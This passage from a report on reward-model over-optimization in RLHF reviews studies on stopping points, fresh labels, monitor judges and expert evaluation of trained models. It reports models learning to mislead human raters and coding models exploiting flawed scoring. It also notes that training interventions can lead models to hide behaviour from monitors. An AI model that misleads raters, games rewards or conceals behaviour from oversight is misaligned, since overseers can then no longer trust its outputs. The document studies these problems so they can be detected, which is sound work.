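Training may also exploit human raters' weaknesses. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to check an answer about a long passage or ten minutes to check a program. People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs after RLHF, although correctness barely changed. They also approved wrong outputs more often, by about 24 points for passages and 18 for programs.

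The size of this effect is in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. For the passage task, the code cut the text so short that the model lacked the information to answer 86% to 88% of questions. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The original paper's first author defended this by pointing out that human judges in an earlier project had not seen the whole text either.

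Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three training setups with the full text and a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of falling as the reward rose. When they kept the newer model but cut the text again, accuracy stayed near chance but did not decline as before, so the change of model also mattered. They did not repeat the human study. Their results suggest that ordinary training misleads people less than the original figures imply if both the model and its judge have the full text. When the judge lacks it, longer training is more likely to produce persuasive answers than correct ones.

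### Choosing a stopping point

To see when quality starts to fall, a developer needs to run a separate evaluation at regular intervals and save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, each time. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes stopping training after a fixed number of consecutive declines in the evaluation score and keeping the best checkpoint. The rule wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy runs, but this rate was measured only in a simulator that assumed simple random noise.

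Small evaluations make false alarms more likely. If quality is flat and results differ only by chance, any four successive results have a 1 in 24 chance of showing three declines in a row, and a long run gives many opportunities for this to happen. Using more prompts at each check helps distinguish a real decline from noise. A false alarm does little more than pause training, because the earlier checkpoints are still available.

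A test on a real model also favored stopping early. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), researchers stopped training when a detector found signs of over-optimization. The resulting Llama 2 7B model did better than models trained to the end with the same kind of reward model, with or without a distance penalty. However, GPT-4 judged the outputs, so the test doesn't show whether experts would see the same gain.

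A step count that worked in one training run is a poor guide to the next. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied programming models that learn to exploit flaws in how their work is scored. The step at which this behavior became dominant varied substantially across training recipes and repeated runs. The paper's simulator, which learns from a few smaller runs, found ways of scheduling the same tasks that let training continue 96.6% longer before the problem appeared. This may help developers who can afford the trial runs, but the study covers programming, where the behavior can often be detected, and not advice or prose.

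### Distance penalties and fresh labels

The evidence that the distance penalty prevents over-optimization is weak, though developers often rely on it for this. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty made true quality plateau earlier without improving the quality reached at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping training early. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths with their largest non-reasoning judge, and quality eventually fell with all of them.

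In the dose example, with the penalty's β at 0.5, dangerous answers would rise to only 7% of the total instead of 60%, but the penalty would hold back genuine improvements with the same score advantage just as much. The penalty is still useful for slowing training enough to leave time for checks.

Fresh labels address the cause more directly, because raters judge the kind of outputs the policy now produces. The developer trains a new reward model on these labels and resumes optimization. Gao and colleagues estimated that dividing a run into k such rounds would add β × d × log k to the final true reward. In the worked example, four rounds would add about 1.5 at the former peak, more than doubling the gain. This assumes that each round works as well as the one before.

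Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of labeling and training on small models and found that later rounds helped less. Their policy had 410 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and its scores were treated as the true reward. Each of the four rounds added labels for 1,000 prompts. In the first round, true reward fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth, true reward stayed positive even at large distances. Most methods gained little after the third round, however, and some over-optimization remained.

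Keeping all the labels from earlier rounds worked best, partly because it gave the reward model more data. The freshness of the labels also mattered, since training on only the newest ones did much better than the first round without using more labels. Restarting each round from the original model was safest, because policies that continued from an over-optimized version often failed to recover. This is another reason to keep early checkpoints.

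Fresh labels from the same cheap raters will repeat those raters' shared errors in every round, so at least some of the new labels should come from experts. Wolf and colleagues, like Gao, used labels that were correct by definition, so the improvement they measured is probably the most that fresh labels from cheap raters could achieve.

### A separate judge and expert labels on the top outputs

Developers can use an AI judge that is not used in training to monitor for problems between expert checks, but they need to calibrate its scores. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets a separate alarm threshold for every combination of judge and task, because judges use different parts of a 0-to-10 scale. A developer can set a threshold by having experts grade some outputs from early and late in training, then finding the judge score that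 best separates the good outputs from the bad.

The monitor should have something the training judge lacks, such as the source document, a search tool or an expert's list of dangerous errors. Switching to another company's model is not enough, since frontier models from different companies made related errors in the tests of judge panels. The monitor's score should also stay out of the reward. Deng and colleagues note that interventions during training can lead models to hide the behavior the detector is meant to catch. Even repeatedly choosing checkpoints by the monitor's score can somewhat favor those that exploit its errors, so a different group of raters should do the final comparison.

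Experts' time during training is best spent on the highest-scoring outputs. Wolf and colleagues point out that reward models are least reliable on these outputs, which training makes more common. In the dose example, 1% of the starting model's answers are dangerous, so an expert who reads 100 random answers will find about one. If all the dangerous answers are among the top-scoring 5%, an expert who reads 100 answers from that group will find about 20. No study discussed here compared labeling top-scoring answers with labeling random ones, so the advantage is inferred from how training works.

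The experts should compare top-scoring answers with ordinary ones from the starting model. The developer can use their labels to train the next reward model, but needs a random sample of the policy's answers to estimate its average quality. If 100 top-scoring answers contain no serious error, the true rate of serious errors among such answers could still be as high as 3%. If experts find a recurring serious error, the developer should return to a checkpoint from before it became common, add expert labels that penalize it, and train again.

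## Testing the trained model with new raters, benchmarks and experts

The scores a developer used to select a trained model aren't a fair final test of it, because the developer chose the model that did well on them. Of the four ways to check a gain, new raters and benchmarks are the cheapest, and most of the training experiments described so far used only one or both of these. InstructGPT is a good example of what these two tests can and can't show.

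### New raters for InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues selected people who were good at spotting harmful outputs and agreed with the researchers on a trial labeling task. The contractors wrote example answers and ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of nine outputs gives 36 preference labels. The researchers used these answers and rankings to train GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model that could continue a text but often failed to follow instructions.

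The same contractors then compared outputs on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, give or take 3 points, but part of that gain came from teaching GPT-3 to treat a prompt as an instruction. When the researchers added an introductory text that helped GPT-3 do this, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT won about 73% of the time against a model trained only on the contractors' written answers. This last comparison is the best measure of what the preference labels added, and the one to look for in any report of a training gain.

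Held-out labelers, who came from the same suppliers as the training labelers but had not taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues found that the held-out labelers agreed with one another on 77.3% of comparisons, and the training labelers on 72.6%. People can agree because they share a taste or a mistake, so the higher figure doesn't show that the unscreened group were better judges.

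The researchers also split the training labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on four groups' labels and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The reward models predicted the held-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Guessing would give 50%, so about seven-eighths of their advantage over guessing carried over to new people. This is good evidence that the reward models had not just picked up the habits of a few individuals. But all five groups had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so the test could not reveal a mistake they all shared.

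The instructions for labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims do seem to have caused one such problem. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that they are partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed several factors before mentioning that the pumpkin might break. GPT-3 had described the pumpkin as a strong magnet, so a rater would be right to prefer InstructGPT's answer. The better model can therefore have the higher win rate and still have a fault that the labels introduced and the win rate doesn't reveal.

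The researchers also generally told labelers to skip items that required expertise they lacked. This keeps bad labels out of the training data, but in a final test it removes many of the questions that non-experts are most likely to get wrong. A developer who allows skipping should report how many items raters skipped and send those items to experts.

### Benchmarks for InstructGPT

The other checks gave mixed results.

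| What the researchers measured | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Invented facts when the prompt supplies the source | 21% of outputs, against 41% |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common false beliefs | Slightly better, except for the smallest model |
| Toxic text when the prompt asks for respect | About 25% less |
| Toxic text without that request | About the same |
| Two tests of social bias | No improvement |
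| Reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and French-to-English translation | Worse |

The drop in invented facts is the strongest evidence that training improved more than the style of the outputs. Labelers counted these errors without an answer key, but they could compare each output with the text in the prompt. Their judgment is therefore more reliable here than it would be on a medical or legal question with no source attached.

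Benchmark scores can also overstate a gain, as the TruthfulQA result shows. In the introduction to the full paper, Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results section, which uses human ratings, they describe the improvement as small. In the acknowledgments, they thank two of the benchmark's creators for pointing out that its automatic scoring had overstated the gain, and in the conference version they write only "more often". A benchmark avoids the problem of a rater's taste only if its scoring does not depend on another imperfect judge.

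Training on preference labels also lowered scores on reading comprehension and translation. The researchers recovered much of this loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original next-word training into the reinforcement learning. Labelers liked the models about equally with and without this change, so the loss would not have shown up in their win rates.

Good benchmark scores don't guarantee a useful model. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of benchmark-style tasks. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Customers mostly wanted open-ended writing, which these collections rarely cover.

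No panel of subject experts judged InstructGPT's outputs, and the researchers didn't track what customers did with the answers. Early in the project they asked labelers whether an output might cause harm, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. The evidence supports the claims that ordinary raters found InstructGPT much more helpful than GPT-3 and that it invented fewer facts when it had a source, but doesn't show that a lawyer or physician would have found its advice more accurate.

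### When raters see near-parity and benchmarks do not

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, Berkeley, fine-tuned small open models on conversations with ChatGPT and found that human ratings and benchmark scores differed sharply. In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, 71 crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The researchers were surprised at first by how good the outputs looked.

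The 70% is less impressive than it sounds because it includes ties. If raters called 40% of the comparisons ties, two equally good models would each match or beat the other on 70% of prompts. Still, the raters plainly thought the imitation was close to the original. The imitation model's answers to Natural Questions, the factual question set mentioned earlier, suggested otherwise.

| Model | Score on Natural Questions |
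|---|---|
| Open model with 13 billion parameters | 20 |
| The same, after imitating ChatGPT on general conversations | 15 |
| The same, after imitating ChatGPT on similar factual questions | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 |

The model had mostly learned ChatGPT's style from the general conversations. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model did so 13% of the time and the trained one 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, both models were asked how actor-critic methods, a family of learning algorithms, improve on an older method called REINFORCE. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct. The trained model's answer had the same structure, with an opening paragraph, a list and a summary, but was completely wrong. A crowd worker would need to know the subject, or spend a long time reading about it, to tell which answer was more accurate.

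GPT-4's ratings of the outputs followed the same trends as the crowd workers' ratings, although GPT-4 favored ChatGPT slightly more. Gudibande and colleagues had removed programming questions because crowd workers could not judge them reliably, so the remaining prompts may have made the imitation models look better than they were. They conclude that evaluations increasingly need subject experts and difficult prompts.

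The crowd was right that the imitation models followed instructions much better than the models they started from, but it mistook similar style for nearly equal knowledge. Models with more parameters did better with both the crowd and the benchmarks. The researchers acknowledge that some of the drop on Natural Questions may also come from a mismatch between chatty training data and a test that calls for answers of a few words. The study did not have experts read the full answers, which could have settled how much of the drop was real.

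These models learned by copying answers, not from preference labels, so the study shows what crowd raters can overlook, but not how training on their labels affects a model. It still weakens the case for InstructGPT, whose raters were also enthusiastic and whose scores also fell on several benchmarks. There is better evidence for InstructGPT's accuracy because it invented fewer facts, but only on tasks with a supplied source.

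### Lawyers judge a legal model

Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal information and news, had lawyers compare its model with leading commercial ones. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained the model from Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters. AI judges supplied much of the feedback, with help from experts. For some preference labels, the judge could read an expert-written document that contained the answer. In reinforcement learning, judges scored many of the outputs against rubrics that experts had written or refined.

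The researchers wanted these judges to score outputs as experts would, but experts could not recheck a judge every time someone changed its prompt. They therefore used a cheaper screen for consistency. The judge scores several outputs for the same prompt, each of them several times, and the researchers calculate

(signal / noise)² = (variance of single scores across outputs / variance when rescoring the same output) − 1

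If the variances are 0.03 and 0.01, the squared ratio is 2 and the ratio is about 1.4. A judge whose scores are unrelated to the outputs has a ratio near 0. Chen and colleagues use this ratio to reject judges whose scores are mostly noise, and they warn that passing does not establish agreement with experts. A judge that consistently rewarded length would pass easily. Chen and colleagues report no agreement rate between the reward judges and experts, so the quality of the training signal depends on what the experts contributed to the rubrics and documents.

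The researchers did directly compare a different judge, which they used for evaluation, with four experienced legal experts. This judge splits a reference answer into required and merely helpful points, then checks how much of the required content an answer covers and how many of the answer's claims the reference supports. Its scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.78, compared with 0.35 for an AI judge that gave one overall score. This result favors detailed criteria over a general impression, but it provides little evidence about the judges that supplied the rewards.

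In the final comparison, 35 attorney editors, from recent graduates to senior staff, wrote 3,035 prompts of the kind they would use at work, about two-thirds of them legal. For each prompt, they saw unlabeled answers from Thomson and a randomly chosen competitor, in random order, and chose one or recorded no preference. They also compared Thomson with a version that had news search but no legal research tools.

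| Prompts and opponent | Thomson preferred | Opponent preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Legal, five competitors | 54% to 64% | 26% to 33% |
| General, GPT-5.5 | 59% | 27% |
| General, GPT-5.6 Sol | 47% | 34% |
| General, GPT-5.6 Terra | 43% | 40% |
| Legal, Thomson without legal tools | 57% | 24% |
| General, Thomson without legal tools | 32% | 39% |

The attorneys clearly preferred Thomson's legal answers, but the tools may explain most of this. Thomson could search the company's legal material, while the competitors had only web search. The Bradley–Terry model gives a rough estimate of the tools' effect. With ties left out, the full system beat the version without legal tools by odds of 57 to 24, or 2.4. It beat the competitors by odds between 54 to 33 (1.6) and 64 to 26 (2.5). Dividing these second odds by 2.4 gives 0.7 to 1.0, so the version without legal tools would have won between about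 41% and 51% of its legal comparisons with the competitors. This estimate is a little unfair to Thomson because that version could not search the web. Even so, the attorneys' preference is not evidence of a training gain.

To isolate the effect of training, attorneys would have to compare Thomson with Qwen3.5 when both have the same tools. Chen and colleagues compare the two models only on benchmarks. The average legal score rose from 73.3 to 78.4, and the score on LegalBench, a public set made up mostly of classification questions, rose from 78.8 to 82.3. A general test of factual accuracy fell from 76.2 to 73.7, and coding fell from 43.9 to 39.9. On these benchmarks, the training seems to have improved legal skills but weakened some others.

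The attorneys also judged each answer separately, replying yes, somewhat or no to questions such as whether it was complete. The researchers converted these replies to average scores between 0 and 100. Thomson's legal answers scored 5 to 10 points higher than its competitors' for completeness and 6 to 9 points higher for usefulness. For legal soundness, they scored between 1.2 points lower and 2.4 points higher. The experts therefore liked Thomson's answers for being more complete and useful, and thought them about as legally sound as the others. More complete answers are often longer, and the researchers did not adjust the win rates for length.

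The developer is also reporting on its own product. Whoever runs such a test chooses the competitors, the tools and the attorneys, and attorneys who had helped write the training rubrics would recognize their own standards in the answers. None of the studies discussed here is an independent expert test of a model trained on cheap preference labels. The closest is the prose experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, in which trained readers preferred the AI passages after fine-tuning, but that model learned from published books rather than preference labels.

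### Setting up an expert test

The test should compare the finished model with the same model just before it was trained on the cheap labels, using the same instructions, tools and settings for both. Comparing it with a competitor's model may be commercially useful but doesn't show whether the labels helped. The developer should test the exact version it plans to release, because an earlier checkpoint may lack faults that appeared late in training.

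Prompts should be a random sample of expected use. Experts who write their own prompts, as they did at Thomson Reuters, know what a useful answer would contain, but the results then depend on what those experts happened to ask. Chen and colleagues advise matching people to narrow specialties, because an experienced cardiologist may not be a competent judge of a radiology question. Similarly, a tax lawyer may not be a competent judge of a securities question.

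Experts should not know which model wrote each answer. Removing the models' names is not enough, because an expert may still recognize a product's usual disclaimer or links to one company's database. The developer should remove such marks or add them to both answers. Each expert should see the new model's answer first in half of the comparisons.

The developer should record the length of every answer and publish both the raw win rate and the win rate adjusted to equal length, using a correction like the one Lee and colleagues used. If the gain disappears after the correction, experts may have preferred the longer answers just for their length, or the extra text may have contained something they needed. Asking experts to mark material they would cut helps distinguish these explanations.

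Experts who have no time to check answers will judge them by the same surface qualities as everyone else. They need the documents, databases and calculators they would use at work, and hourly pay so that checking doesn't cost them money. In the GDPval study, professionals spent more than an hour on each comparison of finished work. A short medical answer might take ten minutes to check, and a contract could take an afternoon. Having experts note errors in both answers before they choose also helps, since a first impression is hard to revise.

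Experts should count serious errors separately, because a new model could win 60% of comparisons with better explanations and still give dangerous advice more often than the old one. Before the test starts, the developer and the experts should agree on which errors count as serious, such as a dose that could injure a patient or a missed filing deadline. Experts then check every answer for these errors, including the answers they prefer.

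### How many comparisons an expert test needs

The number depends on the size of the gain that the developer wants to detect. Suppose the true win rate is p and the test should find a significant difference from 50% in four out of five attempts (80% power, at the usual 5% significance level). The number of independent comparisons is

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
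|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

For most decisions, 194 comparisons is a reasonable target. An observed win rate of 60% would then have a margin of error of about 7 points. But a test of this size would detect a true win rate of 55% only about 28% of the time, so an inconclusive result does not prove that the labels were useless. Dividing the comparisons among four subjects leaves about 48 for each, enough to detect only a very large gain.

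Ties increase the number of prompts a developer needs. The attorneys had no preference in 19% of the legal comparisons between the two versions of Thomson. At that rate, a developer needs about 240 prompts to get 194 decisions.

The comparisons must also be independent. As with panels of AI judges, several experts' votes on the same prompt do not count as separate comparisons. One expert's judgments on different prompts are related too, because someone who dislikes bullet points will dislike them every time. By the formula for effective votes, if two judgments by the same expert have a correlation of 0.05, 200 comparisons count as about 103 independent ones when ten experts make 20 each, and about 167 when 40 experts make five each. At the same correlation, Thomson's roughly 400 legal comparisons per competitor would count as about 260. That is still plenty to detect gaps as wide as the ones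 it reports, so chance is not the main reason to doubt them.

Detecting rare errors requires far larger samples. If serious errors occur in 1% of the old model's answers and 3% of the new one's, 194 answers from each will contain about two and six serious errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Detecting it with the same reliability would take about 770 answers from each model. Even if experts find no serious errors in 194 answers, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. A developer who can't afford to have experts check more answers should add prompts designed to provoke the worst mistakes and report those results separately, because they don't show how common such mistakes are.

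At the $120 an hour assumed in the earlier budget, 240 comparisons cost $2,400 if each takes five minutes and $14,400 if each takes half an hour. To save money, it is better to have experts make fewer comparisons than to give them less time for each. Fewer comparisons widen the margin of error, but rushed experts may end up measuring the wrong thing, even if the margin is narrow.

### Reading a result when experts split

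Experts normally disagree on some pairs, which makes a gain look smaller. Suppose the new model's answer is actually better on 65% of prompts. If two experts agree on 73% of pairs, each is right about 84% of the time under the assumptions used for the pilot, and the observed win rate will be about 60%. If they agree on only 58%, each is right about 70% of the time, and the observed win rate falls to 56%. Detecting the improvement then takes 543 comparisons, compared with 194 at 73% agreement. The expert–expert agreement rate from the pilot is therefore also useful for planning the final test.

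A win rate near 50% is harder to interpret, because quite different situations produce it. The table shows three hypothetical tests with ten experts.

| | No visible difference | Each model better on half the prompts | Experts with opposite standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model's win rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agreement between two experts on the same pair | 50% | 73% | 48% |
| Each expert's own win rate for the new model | About 50% | About 50% | 80% for five experts, 20% for the other five |

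If experts see no difference between the two models, the cheap labels produced no gain that matters to them. If each model is better on half the prompts, the developer should check whether the new model improved on some subjects and got worse on others, and perhaps train again with expert labels for the subjects where it got worse.

Experts who apply opposite standards are easy to mistake for experts who choose at random, because overall agreement is close to chance in both cases. Calculating each expert's win rate separately shows which is happening. For example, five of the lawyers might advise companies and want a short recommendation, while the other five argue in court and want every counterargument. Averaging their votes won't show which kind of answer is better, so the developer has to decide which lawyers the product is for and report the two groups separately.

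To distinguish these cases, at least two experts have to judge some of the same prompts. Fifty shared prompts are enough to tell 73% agreement from 50%, but not to measure agreement precisely. The rest of the budget is better spent on new prompts.

Experts should make all their judgments alone before they discuss any, an order Chen and colleagues recommend for expert labeling in general. The experts then discuss only the disputed items, and a neutral expert settles any that two people can't resolve. This procedure works well for producing reference labels. For a win rate, the original votes should remain the main result, because one confident person can change several votes in a discussion and make the final agreement look stronger than the evidence.

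Disputes about serious errors, by contrast, usually involve a fact that can be checked. If one physician reports a dangerous drug interaction and two others do not mention it, the two may have missed it. A neutral physician should look it up. If the interaction is real, the answer counts as containing a serious error, even if all three physicians preferred that answer.
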